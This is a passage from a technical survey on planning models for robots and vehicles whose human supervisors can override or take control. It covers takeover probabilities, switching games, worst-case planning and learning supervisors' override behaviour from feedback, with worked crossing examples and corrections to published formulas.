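| Best operator, counting human cost | 52.4 | 174.9 |
| Levels of autonomy and the operator's condition | 24.4 | 188.2 |

Adding the operator's condition to the competence-aware system raised the total reward by 72. Among the methods that only chose an operator, counting the human cost raised the reward by about as much. The full model earned 13 more than the best of those methods because it chose the action and the level of autonomy together, instead of switching between policies computed separately for each operator.

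The system also learned how the operators respond. When the state included the operator's condition, the system learned to choose the best level of autonomy every time. It chose the best level at most 78% of the time when the condition was left out, because it was averaging over different conditions.

In a second test, a delivery vehicle in a simulated town had two remote operators, one sometimes busy and the other with an unreliable connection. The full model had the lowest average cost on all eight routes. Depending on the route, its cost was between 1% and 19% lower than that of the competence-aware system that ignored the operators' condition.

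### Asking questions to gauge attention

An agent that can't observe a human's attention can ask a question and see how the human responds. Pant, Thoravi Kumaravel and colleagues studied this in *Modeling and Influencing Human Attentiveness in Autonomy-to-Human Perception Hand-offs*, for a self-driving car that sometimes needs a person to identify an object on the road. The person only identifies the object, and the car keeps driving itself.

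They tested the idea with a ten-minute online game. Participants watched a simulated car from above and had four seconds to label an object when the car asked. For half of the time, they also did arithmetic as a distraction. The car needed help with every third object. Before some of these requests, it also asked about an object it could already identify, to draw the participant's attention back to the road. The technical report by Pant and colleagues gives usable data from 39 of the 56 participants.

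The arithmetic slowed responses by 364 milliseconds on average and reduced the share of correct answers by 7%. When participants were distracted, an extra question about the previous object, ten seconds earlier, made their next response 154 milliseconds faster, or about 7%. Without the distraction, the extra questions had no significant effect on response time. They didn't significantly improve accuracy in either case.

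Pant and colleagues then fitted a POMDP with two hidden levels of attention to the data. The speed and accuracy of each answer are evidence about the participant's attention, and asking a question can also raise that attention. In simulations, a policy based on this model raised the share of correct answers from 92.8% to 98.2% and asked 0.83 extra questions for each real one. A simpler rule, which asked an extra question whenever the person was probably inattentive, got 95.9% correct answers with 2.9 extra questions for each real one.

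The gain of 5.4 percentage points came from a simulated person who followed the same model that Pant and colleagues used to choose the questions, and real participants had shown no significant improvement in accuracy, so it is much weaker evidence than the faster responses. Their experiment allowed only one extra question every ten seconds, and they suggest that finer timing might help. The faster responses saved 154 milliseconds, which is also small for a driver who needs several seconds to take the wheel.

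Suppose the robot at the kerb first signals to its supervisor, with the same chances of an answer as before: 0.9 if the supervisor is attentive and 0.3 if not. An answer again raises its belief that the supervisor is attentive to 0.75, so it takes the detour. Without an answer, the belief falls to 0.125 and the robot makes up to two attempts to cross. Signalling lowers the average cost from 9.5 to 8.3, so it is worthwhile if the signal costs less than about 1.2. A question that also changes attention can be harmful when an attentive human is more likely to override.

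Now suppose the signal also makes a third of the lax supervisors who don't answer become attentive. After no answer, the belief is about 0.42 and the robot should make only one attempt. The average cost returns to 9.5, so the signal doesn't help even if sending it adds no cost. A builder should measure how a question changes the supervisor's behaviour as well as how much the robot learns from the answer.

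### When hidden information still leaves an SSP

Treating each belief as a state turns a model with hidden information into one that the agent can fully observe. The agent always knows its own belief, and the update rule gives the probability of each next belief. But there may be infinitely many beliefs, and the standard results for SSPs assume a finite number of states. In the crossing example, repeated overrides give beliefs of 0.5, 0.8, 0.94, 0.985 and so on.

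*Planning in Stochastic Environments with Goal Uncertainty* (Saisubramanian, Wray and colleagues, 2018) describes a useful exception, the goal-uncertain SSP. The agent knows where it is but not which of several possible goals are real. For example, a rescue robot may know which rooms a victim could be in, but not which room the victim is in. The possible goals don't change during the task.

In most states, the agent learns nothing about the goals. When it reaches a possible goal, it learns for certain whether that goal is real. Some other states, called landmarks, may also give certain information about nearby goals. Saisubramanian and colleagues prove that the number of reachable beliefs is finite, because each observation either rules out possibilities for certain or leaves the belief unchanged. For instance, if one victim could be in any of four rooms, there are only 15 possible beliefs,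 one for each non-empty set of rooms that the robot hasn't ruled out.

The model also provably reduces to an SSP whose states combine these beliefs with the agent's position. The reduction requires the two standard conditions, and the agent must always recognise when it has finished. If ordinary states gave noisy clues about the goals, the number of beliefs could grow exponentially with the number of steps, and the reduction to a finite SSP would no longer be guaranteed.

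A finite model may still be large. In tests with a simulated planetary rover, an optimal solver took 191 seconds on a problem with eight possible goals and 833 seconds on one with nine. A faster approximate method solved the nine-goal problem in under two seconds, but its plan had a cost about 25% higher.

Part of this argument applies to hidden takeover behaviour. The agent can observe the task and needs a belief only about the human. A supervisor's skill may stay fixed for a whole trip, as the goals do. Recognising the end of the task is easier than in the rescue problem, because the robot can detect when it has reached the door. If the supervisor logs in by name and the system has a reliable record of how that person behaves, one observation is enough to identify the behaviour, and the model is a finite SSP.

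But the assumption about observations usually fails. An override is only a noisy clue, since lax supervisors override too, and the agent gets a clue at almost every step. Attention also changes, so even certain knowledge goes out of date. If an attentive supervisor has a 10% chance of becoming lax at each step, and a lax one has the same chance of becoming attentive, the agent's belief that the supervisor is attentive falls from 1 to 0.9 after one step and 0.82 after two. Updating the belief this way also assumes that the human's choices are random events with fixed probabilities, which may not suit a supervisor who overrides to influence the agent.

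Saisubramanian and colleagues leave open which other conditions keep the number of beliefs manageable. For takeovers, the builder can sometimes limit the number. In the crossing example, the robot should never make another attempt once its belief passes $5/9$, so the model needs only two kerb states, one before the first override and one after it. Regular checks can also limit the number. If they reveal the supervisor's condition at least every ten steps, the belief depends only on the result of the last check and what has happened since. With two possible observations at each step, at most 1,024 histories can follow each check result by the tenth step.

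The builder must also check that the goal can still be reached with every type of human. Suppose the footbridge is closed and one supervisor in a hundred overrides every attempt, while the others override 20%. One trip in a hundred then never ends, so the expected cost is infinite. But a model with one average supervisor, who overrides with probability 0.208, predicts a cost of 3.8 and passes the backward search.

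The remedy is to run the backward search on pairs of task state and human type, as though the agent could observe both. If the search reaches every pair and the same actions are allowed for every type, a proper policy exists even though the type is hidden. One such policy chooses at random among the allowed actions, because it will eventually follow a path to the goal whatever the human's type.

This shortcut doesn't work if the agent has to avoid dead ends. Suppose one supervisor parks the robot permanently if it tries to cross, and another does so if it takes the footbridge. Each supervisor leaves one route safe, so a search that treats the supervisor's type as visible finds a safe plan for each. But a robot that doesn't know who is on duty has no safe route unless it can find out before it leaves the kerb.

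## When the human's decision to take over depends on the agent

A takeover probability $q$ that depends on the state and the action covers some of a human's reactions, such as a supervisor overriding more often when the robot crosses in heavy traffic. But $q$ doesn't cover reactions to the robot's whole policy, such as a supervisor watching more closely after learning that the robot always crosses. Adding a belief about a hidden supervisor doesn't help if the supervisor's modeled behavior is the same under every plan.

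Suppose that in the crossing example the supervisor overrides 20% of attempts when the robot rarely crosses and 60% when it crosses on every trip. As before, an override returns the robot to the kerb and the detour costs 10. From a trial with few crossings, the builder estimates that crossing costs 3.75 and has the robot always cross. This makes the supervisor nervous, and the higher override rate raises the cost of crossing to 12.5. If the builder measures $q$ again and re-plans, the robot returns to the detour, the supervisor relaxes, and the cycle starts over.

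In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) study environments that change in response to the deployed policy. They call a policy stable if no other policy does better in the environment it produces, so re-planning would not change it. They call a policy optimal if it gives the best result once the environment has responded. Suppose $q$ rises linearly with the share of trips on which the robot crosses. Crossing on five trips in six is then stable, because $q$ is 0.53 and both routes cost 10. Crossing on half of the trips has a lower average cost, 8.3, but it isn't stable, because crossing then costs 6.7 and a planner that treats $q$ as fixed would cross more often.

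Repeated measuring and re-planning can therefore settle on a poor policy or never settle. Mandal and colleagues prove that it converges to a stable policy when the environment responds smoothly and the objective includes a large enough penalty for concentrating on a few states and actions. The required penalty grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1, so the result gives no guarantee for an undiscounted SSP. In a small simulation from *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), repeated retraining never left its starting policy, which was already stable, while a new algorithm found a better one.

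These methods need data on how the human responds to different policies, but they don't need a theory of why the human reacts. A builder without such data has to assume something about the human's motives.

### A human who shares the agent's objective

The strongest assumption is that the human and the agent want the same thing and agree on how the world works. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Flip-Team*, use it to plan both sides of a takeover together. As in the handover model of Wray and colleagues, the state records who has control. At each step the human and the agent each either stay idle or act to change the controller. When the agent has control, there are three outcomes worth considering:

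- Both stay idle, and the agent keeps control.
- The human attempts an override, which succeeds with probability $p$.
- The human takes over and the agent requests it, so the handover is certain.

The agent could also make a request that the human ignores, but this only adds the cost of the request. Control passes from the human to the agent only if both agree.

Let $V_A$ and $V_H$ be the expected remaining costs if the agent or the human has control at the next step, and let $\Delta = V_A - V_H$ be the cost advantage of human control. A takeover attempt costs the human $h$, and a request costs the agent $c$. Measured from $V_H$, the three choices cost

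$$\text{keep: } \Delta, \qquad \text{override: } (1-p)\Delta + h, \qquad \text{handover: } h + c.$$

The team should choose the option with the lowest cost. An override attempt is better than keeping control when $\Delta > h/p$, and a handover is better than keeping control when $\Delta > h+c$. A handover is better than an override attempt when $\Delta > c/(1-p)$.

The proof in *Flip-Team* attaches the condition $\Delta \le c/(1-p)$ to the override case, as does the description of the rule in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026). However, the layout of the printed rule makes the condition look like a requirement for keeping control. Read that way, the rule prescribes a handover when $p=0.5$, $h=10$, $c=1$ and $\Delta=3$, because $\Delta$ exceeds $c/(1-p)=2$, even though a handover costs 11 and keeping control costs 3. With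 the condition attached to the override case, the rule prescribes keeping control whenever $\Delta < h/p$, which is correct at $\Delta=3$ but not at every value of $\Delta$.

| Advantage of human control $\Delta$ | Keep control | Attempt an override | Agree a handover | Best choice | Printed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 11.5 | 11 | Keep | Keep |
| 15 | 15 | 17.5 | 11 | Handover | Keep |
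| 25 | 25 | 22.5 | 11 | Handover | Handover |

With these costs, the printed rule is wrong whenever $\Delta$ is between 11 and 20. The proof compares keeping control with an override attempt, and an override attempt with a handover, but never compares keeping control with a handover. At $\Delta=15$, neither side can improve on keeping control by acting alone. The human's attempt would raise the cost to 17.5 and the agent's request would raise it to 16, while changing together would lower it to 11.

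The correct rule depends on whether $p$ exceeds $h/(h+c)$, a threshold that Banik and Hovakimyan also derive. If it does, the team should keep control when $\Delta$ is below $h/p$, attempt an override when $\Delta$ is between $h/p$ and $c/(1-p)$, and agree a handover when $\Delta$ is larger. The printed rule is right in this case. If $p$ is below the threshold, an override attempt is never the best choice, and the team should switch from keeping control to a handover at $\Delta = h+c$. In the example the threshold is $10/11$, so overrides are worth attempting only if they succeed more than about 91% of the time.

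The error may affect some of the published simulations, because several use a $p$ below the threshold. In a simulated quadrotor descent, for instance, the threshold is 0.6, but under the published policy the human attempts overrides early in the descent, when $p$ is 0.3.

The papers also define $p$ differently. In *Flip-Team* it is the chance that an attempt succeeds, which might depend on delays in the interface. The quadrotor paper uses the same formula but defines $p$ as the human's propensity to override. A person who doesn't intervene shouldn't incur the cost of intervening, so under this definition the expected human cost should be $ph$ instead of $h$. An override is then better than keeping control whenever $\Delta > h$, regardless of $p$, and the threshold $h/(h+c)$ no longer applies. A builder should decide what $p$ measures before using either formula.

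In *Flip-Team*, the plan determines the takeover probability $q$, which equals $p$ where the plan calls for an override attempt, 1 where it calls for a handover, and 0 elsewhere. Since both sides minimise the same cost, the game is equivalent to a Markov decision process in which each pair of choices is one action.

Planning in these papers covers a fixed number of steps, so every plan ends and has a finite cost. A proper policy therefore need not exist, but time may run out before the task is finished, and the builder has to set a final cost for that outcome. Without the time limit, the two standard conditions for an SSP apply again.

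The simulated gains from switching were modest. In the quadrotor test, the average cost was 40.5 with planned switching, 43.2 with the human always in control and 45.6 with the agent always in control. Planned switching therefore reduced the cost by 6% and 11%, although the paper's conclusion gives 35% and 47%. A simple rule that called in the human whenever the tracking error was large had the highest cost, 55.3. In a lane-keeping test in *Flip-Team*, planned switching lowered a bound on the worst-case cost by about 19% compared with the agent alone, but by only about 1% compared with the human alone.

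A correctly computed plan has the lowest expected cost of any joint plan, provided that both the human and the agent follow it. That assumption is reasonable for a trained operator who follows a written protocol, if the costs include the operator's effort, but poor for a passer-by who has access to an emergency stop, doesn't know the plan and doesn't care about the robot's delivery time.

### Objectives that only partly agree

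In *Flip Co-op*, an earlier version of the model, Banik and Hovakimyan (2025) suggest that $p$ falls below 1 because the human and the agent value outcomes differently. They therefore also give each side its own costs, set $p$ to 1 and look for a potential function, a single function that changes by the same amount as a player's own cost whenever that player alone changes its choice. When the human has control, such a function exists only if both sides agree on $\Delta$, which measures how much better one controller is than the other. The two sides can still disagree about the effort of switching.

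In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) use a similar condition for handovers. At each step, the agent either acts or asks, and the human either trusts or oversees it. The human can change the action or shut the agent down only at steps where the agent asks and the human oversees. Suppose the game has a potential function and the agent is penalized for asking. They prove that if the agent gains by switching from asking to acting alone in a state, the switch can't make the human worse off.

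In their grid simulation, the original policy took the agent through lava. The simulated human knew nothing about the task and could only replace the agent's move with a random one that avoided the lava. The agent learned when to ask, and the human separately learned when to oversee. The agent then finished the task without entering the lava.

Overman and Bayati treat their conditions as a specification that the designer should meet by setting costs and penalties. A designer can do this for the agent, and for the language models that played both roles in their main experiment, but can't set a real supervisor's preferences the same way. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the assumed costs match those preferences. Their model also lets the human override the agent only when the agent asks, so it doesn't suit a robot whose supervisor can seize the controls at any time.

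### A human with a different picture of the world

In *Multi-View Decision Processes*, Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues (2017) give the human and the agent the same rewards but different transition probabilities, so the two may disagree about risk. They assume that the agent's probabilities are correct and that the agent knows the human's. The agent commits to a policy, and the human then chooses the best response under their own probabilities. In what they call an intervention game, the human can override any action at a cost.

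Suppose the robot can cross directly at a cost of 2, use a marked crossing at a cost of 4, or take the footbridge at a cost of 10. A collision costs 200. Its true probability is 0.5% on the direct route and 0.25% at the marked crossing, but the supervisor believes both risks are twenty times as high as they are. Before the robot leaves the kerb, the supervisor can override the robot at a cost of 5 and send it over the footbridge, for a total cost of 15.

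| Route the robot commits to | True cost if left alone | Cost the supervisor expects | Supervisor's response | Actual expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3 | 22 | Override | 15 |
| Marked crossing | 4.5 | 14 | None | 4.5 |
| Footbridge | 10 | 10 | None | 10 |

If a robot assumes the supervisor shares its beliefs, it chooses the direct route, expecting a cost of 3 but incurring 15. A robot that knows the supervisor's beliefs chooses the marked crossing. It can't achieve a cost of 3, but it avoids the override.

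Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove that the same ordering holds in general: an agent that knows the human's model can do at least as well as one that assumes agreement, but no better than if the human's model were correct. They also bound the loss from assuming agreement, but the bound is loose. At the discount factor of 0.95 used in their simulations, it exceeds the largest possible total reward unless the two models differ by less than about 0.03. It grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1, so it gives no guarantee for an undiscounted SSP.

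They tested the method on a simulated highway, where the human overestimated the risk of accidents in the fast lanes, and on a task of finding food while maintaining a shelter. In both, an agent that knew the human's model earned considerably more reward than one that assumed the human would agree with it. When the penalty for overriding was small, assuming agreement was worse than following the human's mistaken plan, because the human imposed that plan anyway and incurred the penalty for each override.

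The planning problem is harder than an SSP because what the human does now depends on what the agent has committed to do later, so the planner can't choose the best action in each state separately. The Bellman equation no longer guarantees an optimal policy, and the best policy may depend on the states already visited. Dimitrakakis and colleagues find an approximate solution by working backwards from a time limit. In their tests, a stationary policy taken from that solution did about as well as the time-dependent one, and random choices helped slightly.

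This model suits a supervisor who has watched the agent long enough to know what it will do, and whose mistaken beliefs the builder has measured. It also requires confidence that the agent, rather than the supervisor, is right. In the example, raising the cost of an override above 12 stops the supervisor from overriding the agent on the direct route, and the expected cost falls to 3. If the supervisor's estimate of the risk is correct, the same change raises the expected cost from 15 to 22.

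### Planning for the worst case

A builder who can't say what the human wants or believes can plan for the most harmful response. The human becomes an opponent who tries to raise the agent's cost. If the human sees the agent's action $a$ before choosing a response $b$, the Bellman equation becomes

$$V(s) = \min_a \max_b \Big[ C(s,a,b) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a,b)\,V(s') \Big], \qquad V(g)=0.$$

Yu (2014), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Games and Q-Learning*, gives conditions under which such a game keeps the main properties of an SSP, including when both sides choose at once:

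- The agent has a policy with a finite cost against every policy of the opponent.
- The opponent has a policy that prevents the agent's cost from falling without limit.
- Any pair of policies that might never reach the goal has an infinite total cost, positive or negative, from some state.

The equation then has a unique solution, value iteration converges to it, and both sides have optimal stationary policies, which may have to be random if both choose at once. When every step has a positive cost, the only condition to check is that the agent has a policy that reaches the goal with certainty whatever the human does. This is a stronger requirement than having a proper policy, which can rely on the human to help some of the time.

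The backward search can test this requirement if it adds a state only when some action has a chance of leading into the set however the human responds. In the crossing example with the footbridge closed, the search never adds the kerb, because the supervisor might override every attempt. These games can also be harder to solve than an SSP. They include simple stochastic games. *Should Sports Professionals Consider Their Adversary's Strategy?* (2023) reported that no polynomial-time algorithm was known for them.

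In *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators*, Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues (2015) compare this approach with fixed probabilities. Their simulated drone surveys up to six points on a road network. The operator steers its camera, makes the drone circle again if an image is poor, and picks the next road at three checkpoints.

In the version with fixed probabilities, the operator's workload is equally likely to be low or high. In the main example, the operator gets a good image 90% of the time at low workload and 80% at high workload. More proficient operators finished the mission sooner, and the mission took longer when high workload reduced accuracy more. Fatigue also slowed the mission, though it seemed to have less effect than accuracy. If the workload is drawn again for each attempt, the operator in the main example needs about 1.2 attempts per image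 on average, while one who succeeds 20% of the time at low workload and 10% at high workload needs about 6.7.

The operator's choice of roads had the largest effect on the trade-off between speed and avoiding restricted zones. On one mission, the best plan used 8 units of fuel with an operator who always avoided these zones. With an operator willing to enter them, the best plan used 5 units but took the drone through a zone. Feng and colleagues invented the parameters to match general trends in research on human performance, so these results follow from their assumptions and don't measure how real operators affect a mission.

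In the game version, the operator may choose any road at a checkpoint. A fully hostile operator could send the drone around the same three points forever. Feng and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the operator leaves the choice to the drone with some minimum probability. The more often the operator does so, the shorter the finishing time the drone can guarantee. On a shorter mission, the worst-case time was about 3,500 units when the operator made every choice at the checkpoints, while the fastest plan for one fixed pattern of choices took about 400.

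The same kind of limit makes the worst case useful at the crossing. Suppose the builder knows only that the supervisor overrides each attempt with probability at most $u$, whatever has happened before. The expected cost of crossing is then at most $(2+5u)/(1-u)$. If $u$ is 0.5, this bound is 9, which is below the expected cost of the detour, so the robot can cross. The bound holds even if the supervisor reacts to the plan, as long as the override probability never exceeds $u$. If $u$ is 0.6, the bound is 12.5 and the robot should take the detour, although crossing would be far better if the supervisor actually overrode 20% of attempts.

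Feng and colleagues generalise this idea to a region of permitted behaviour, such as a range of probabilities for each road. A larger region protects against more kinds of operator but gives a more cautious plan. They suggest finding the part of the region that most limits performance and collecting data on whether operators ever behave that way. In the crossing example, the builder needs to know only whether $u$ is below $8/15$. If it is, the robot should cross whether the supervisor is cooperative, mistaken or hostile.

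## Estimating the takeover model from experience

A robot's builder rarely knows in advance how often a supervisor will override it. Basich and colleagues therefore have the agent estimate the feedback profile $\lambda$ and the human transition function $\tau$ from its own records of the state, the action, the level of autonomy and the human's response. This adds no work for the human, because every response comes from help the agent needed anyway.

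### Counting responses

The simplest estimate of $q$ is the share of past attempts that ended in an override. With few attempts this share jumps about, so the builder can add a prior, which works like a few imaginary attempts. With one imaginary override and one imaginary uninterrupted attempt, $k$ overrides in $n$ real attempts give

$$\hat q = \frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

The estimate starts at 0.5, matching the uniform starting profile in Basich and colleagues' simulations. The builder can estimate $\tau$ in the same way, by counting how often the human returns control in each state. These data build up more slowly because they come only from takeovers. At $q=0.2$, a hundred attempts give about twenty observations of $\tau$.

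A prior can hide the fact that the agent cannot reach the goal. If a supervisor has refused all 200 requests, the estimated chance of approval is still about 0.005, so the backward search will find a path to the goal. Raw counts can instead make a reachable goal look unreachable. Three overrides in three attempts give $\hat q=1$, and if the footbridge is closed, the estimated model then has no proper policy. A sensible compromise is to run the search on only the recorded transitions and collect more data wherever it finds no path to the goal.

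### How errors in the estimate grow

In the crossing example, where each override returns the robot to the kerb, the expected cost of crossing can also be written as $7/(1-q)-5$ minutes. A robot that estimates $q=0.5$ expects crossing to take 9 minutes, so it crosses instead of taking the 10-minute detour. If $q$ is really 0.9, crossing takes 65 minutes on average. Overestimating $q$ does much less harm. A robot that estimates 0.9 when $q$ is really 0.5 takes the detour and loses 1 minute per trip on average, and no overestimate can lose more than 8 minutes.

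The cost also becomes more sensitive to $q$ as $q$ rises. Going from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.3 minutes, while going from 0.90 to 0.91 adds 7.8. As with a supervisor of unknown type, planning with a single average value of $q$ underestimates the cost of crossing. After five overrides in ten attempts, $\hat q$ is 0.5 and the predicted cost is 9 minutes. Averaged over the posterior distribution of $q$, the cost of crossing until it succeeds is 10.4 minutes, which is more than the detour.

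Tarbouriech, Pirotta and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model*, give a general limit on such errors when the costs are known. For each action, add up the absolute differences between the estimated and true transition probabilities, and let $\eta$ be the largest such sum. Let $V'$ be the highest cost that the estimated model predicts for a policy from any state, and $c_{\min}$ the lowest cost of a step. A version of their result that always holds is that if $\eta V' < 2c_{\min}$, a policy that is proper in the estimated model is also proper in reality, and its true cost is at most

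$$\frac{V'}{1-\eta V'/(2c_{\min})}.$$

The printed result also allows $\eta V'$ to equal $2c_{\min}$. Its limit is $(1+2\eta V'/c_{\min})V'$, which is too low when $\eta V'$ exceeds $1.5\,c_{\min}$. The crossing example shows this if the supervisor's effort has no cost. An estimate of $q=0.5$ then predicts a cost of 4, but if $q$ is really 0.9, $\eta$ is 0.8 and the true cost is 20. The formula above gives 20, while the printed one gives 16.8.

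For small errors, the gap between predicted and true cost is at most about $\eta V'^2/(2c_{\min})$. A task with ten times the cost therefore needs probabilities a hundred times as accurate to keep the same bound.

### States with little or no data

A robot that always follows its current estimate may stop learning too early. Suppose it starts with $\hat q=0.5$ and tries to cross. If the supervisor overrides that first attempt, the estimate rises to 2/3 and the predicted cost to 16. The robot then takes the detour on every later trip and never collects the data that would correct its estimate. With a true $q$ of 0.2, about one robot in four eventually gets stuck this way, and each later trip has a cost of 10 instead of 3.75.

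Data from similar states can prevent this. If supervisors override a fifth of attempts at comparable crossings, the builder might start the estimate for the new crossing with two imaginary overrides in ten attempts. One real override then raises the estimate only to 0.27, and the robot keeps crossing. In the journal version, Basich and colleagues share data between states with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

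Sharing what is learned between situations is risky where a small difference between them matters. In the 2020 simulation of a car passing an obstacle, the car does not change its estimate for any other distance when it is permitted to edge out with an oncoming vehicle far away. It does, however, share what it learns between different stretches of single-lane road.

Another remedy is to try uncertain actions some of the time. Thompson sampling, which *Bayesian learning for the stochastic shortest path problem* uses, chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the data. With a uniform prior and one override in one attempt, there is a 28% chance that $q$ is below the threshold of $8/15$, so the robot would still cross 28% of the time. The paper applies the method to action values rather than a takeover model, and it warns that a common simplification can give substantial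 probability to policies that never reach the goal.

If the builder has only a fixed log and the robot cannot experiment, caution makes more sense. Rigter's *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes how a planner that treats a model learned from fixed data as accurate tends to choose plans that rely on the parts the data do not cover, where the model is least accurate. One defence is to plan with the highest plausible $q$ given the data. After two uninterrupted attempts, the 95% upper limit on $q$ is 0.78 and crossing could cost 26, so a cautious robot takes the detour. After four, the limit falls to 0.53 and crossing is just worthwhile.

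### Asking permission to try a new level

Trying a new level of autonomy can be dangerous because the agent may be unable to predict how the human will respond. Under a rule Basich and colleagues call gated exploration, the agent occasionally picks a level next to one it already uses. If the autonomy profile $\kappa$ forbids that level, the agent must ask the human for permission. $\kappa$ changes only if the human approves, in which case the level is added for that state and action. For example, a car that has rarely been overridden in clear daylight might ask to overtake unsupervised in those conditions.

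The agent picks each level with probability proportional to $e^{-x}$, where $x$ is the level's expected cost. It therefore favors levels with a low expected cost, but how strongly depends on the unit of cost. Between levels that cost 2 and 3.75 minutes, the agent picks the first 85% of the time. If the same costs were given in seconds, it would almost never pick the second. In the journal version's experiments, a level becomes more likely each time the agent doesn't pick it, which avoids this problem.

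Basich and colleagues prove that if $\kappa$ starts with only levels the human would allow, gated exploration adds only allowed levels. But a level counts as allowed if the human would approve it with any probability above zero. If a supervisor wrongly approves one request in a hundred, an agent that asks a hundred times has a 63% chance of getting permission. The builder should therefore limit repeated requests.

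### What the convergence proof requires

A system is level-optimal if it uses the least-cost level of autonomy in every state, judged by the human's true response probabilities. Basich and colleagues proved in 2020 that a system with gated exploration becomes level-optimal as feedback accumulates without limit, whatever its initial $\lambda$. They assume the following:

- The human is consistent, giving nearly always the same response to the same request.
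- The human is stationary, so that response probabilities depend only on the current situation and do not drift.
- The estimate of $\lambda$ converges to the human's true response probabilities.
- The agent never permanently neglects any pair of state and action.
- A path of neighbouring levels leads from the initial $\kappa$ to the best level, and the human would permit every level on it.

The journal version shows that the third premise follows from the law of large numbers if each response is an independent draw from a fixed distribution.

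**Consistency** matters less than its place in the list might suggest, because estimates based on counts also converge for a supervisor who approves half of all requests at random. Basich and colleagues accept that the system then still finds its best level, though that level may involve a lot of human help. But inconsistency slows learning. In the journal version's driving simulation, a human who followed fixed rules 80% of the time had to give about twice as many responses as one who followed them at least 90% of the time.

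**Stationarity** is harder to defend, because people adjust to what they see the system do. Basich and colleagues argue that responses will stabilize once the human knows the system, provided the system's abilities stay fixed. They tested a simulated human whose consistency started at 0.6 and rose by 0.1 per trip, and the system learned about as fast as with a consistent human. The test was mild, because the simulated human became fully consistent after four trips out of a hundred.

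Slower change is more of a problem for simple counts. Suppose a supervisor overrides half of the first 50 attempts and then, having learned to trust the robot, a fifth of later ones. The overall share of overrides takes another 250 attempts to fall to 25%. Using only recent records lets the estimate adapt faster but makes it noisier.

Fatigue may keep changing the override rate, because it returns with every shift. If the rate climbs steadily from 10% to 50% during a shift, the estimate converges to about 30%, which is too high early in the shift and too low late in it. Adding the time on shift to the state would fix that. A tired supervisor may instead override less because they miss things, which looks the same in the records as growing trust. The robot would then ask for more autonomy just when the supervisor is least able to judge the request. The builder should check attention separately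 before letting a falling override rate loosen $\kappa$.

Neglect is almost unavoidable in practice because a good policy avoids most states. Learning can also defeat its own purpose, because an agent that finds a level at which nobody intervenes stops receiving feedback and may not notice if the human later changes their mind.

The permitted path can fail with an ordinary supervisor who is happy to approve requests or to leave the robot alone but refuses to watch it. Supervised autonomy lies between those two levels, so the robot can never get from one to the other. The builder can fix this by making those two levels adjacent.

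The theorem also covers only $\lambda$. The best level depends on $\tau$ too, so the agent needs an accurate estimate of what the human does after taking control. The theorem also doesn't establish how fast the agent learns, so this has to be measured in experiments.

### The campus robot and the car

The 2020 paper tested the system on a simulated campus, where a delivery robot had to use crosswalks and open doors. Door colours showed which doors it could open, but their meaning changed from building to building. The robot was at first limited to no autonomy or verified autonomy at these obstacles, but it could act unsupervised elsewhere.

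When every trip had the same delivery, the robot learned to use the best level in nearly all the states it could reach. This took 150 episodes and about 275 feedback signals. Across all states, the share where it used the best level stopped rising at about 90%, because the robot no longer visited the rest. The table gives the share of actions at each level.

| Level | Episode 0 | Episode 25 | Episode 100 | Episode 150 |
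|---|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | 12.5% | 25% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| Verified | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Supervised | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsupervised | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

The robot first asked for approval, then experimented under supervision, and finally either acted alone or left the action to the human. With a random delivery on each trip, it used the best level in about 95% of states by episode 150 and in nearly all states by episode 450, after about 375 signals. Varying the deliveries slowed the robot's learning on any one route but prepared it for routes it had not yet driven.

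The car that had to pass an obstacle reached nearly 90% with fewer than 60 signals, most of them from the first 20 episodes. It eventually passed the obstacle entirely unsupervised. On a similar task in the journal version, the system needed just over 100 signals to choose the best level in every reachable state, partly because the rule for granting permission was stricter.

These numbers are encouraging but come from simulated humans who followed simple rules. In the journal version, even permission followed a formula, which let the system add the unsupervised level if the estimated chance of an override was below 15%, or 5% for the obstacle. The best level in that version was also always one of the two extremes. Finding it is easier than estimating $\lambda$ accurately, and the system might need many more signals to find the best level for a supervisor if it lies in between.

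### When responses look random

A supervisor may seem to respond at random because the model lacks something that the supervisor can see. Suppose a robot gets approval for half of its requests to open a door. If the human approves every light door and refuses every heavy one, adding the door's weight to the state makes the responses predictable. Basich and colleagues automate this with a method called state-space refinement:

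1. Find a state and action with at least 30 records for which the model cannot predict any response with confidence.
2. Look among the features that the robot can sense but does not yet use for those that correlate best with the responses there.
3. Retrain the feedback profile with the best candidate, using 75% of the data.
4. Add the feature to the state if it improves predictions on the other 25% by enough.

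The last step guards against coincidence. With 30 records and 20 irrelevant features, the strongest correlation will typically be about 0.4 by chance alone.

In another simulation of the campus robot, the human's responses depended on visibility at crosswalks and on the size and type of doors, none of which the initial model included. On random deliveries, the robot with refinement reached the best level in nearly all states, while the robot without refinement improved by only a few percentage points. On a fixed delivery, the robot without refinement stayed below 40% even among the states it visited, over 40 points behind the robot with refinement, and used more than 100 extra signals. Its costs also remained much higher than it predicted.

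Even with refinement, the robot on the fixed delivery never learned that visibility mattered, because it used only one crosswalk and visibility never varied. A builder who wants the system to find such features has to vary the routes.

The journal version repeated the test with simulated passengers, such as a cautious one who took over in bad weather and a conscientious one who worried about holding up traffic. The method added only features that the passengers used. Without the method, the car in the obstacle task handed full control to the human in many states where it could sometimes have driven itself.

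The journal version also includes a little data from two human safety drivers in a prototype car. Their overrides correlated with different features, and only weakly. The strongest correlation was about 0.40 for one driver and 0.55 for the other. Basich and colleagues conclude that no single feedback model fits everyone and that experts will struggle to list every relevant feature in advance. The first conclusion seems right, although two drivers is a small sample. The correlations could also be weak because drivers are partly unpredictable, which adding features would not fix.

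### How much data a near-optimal plan needs

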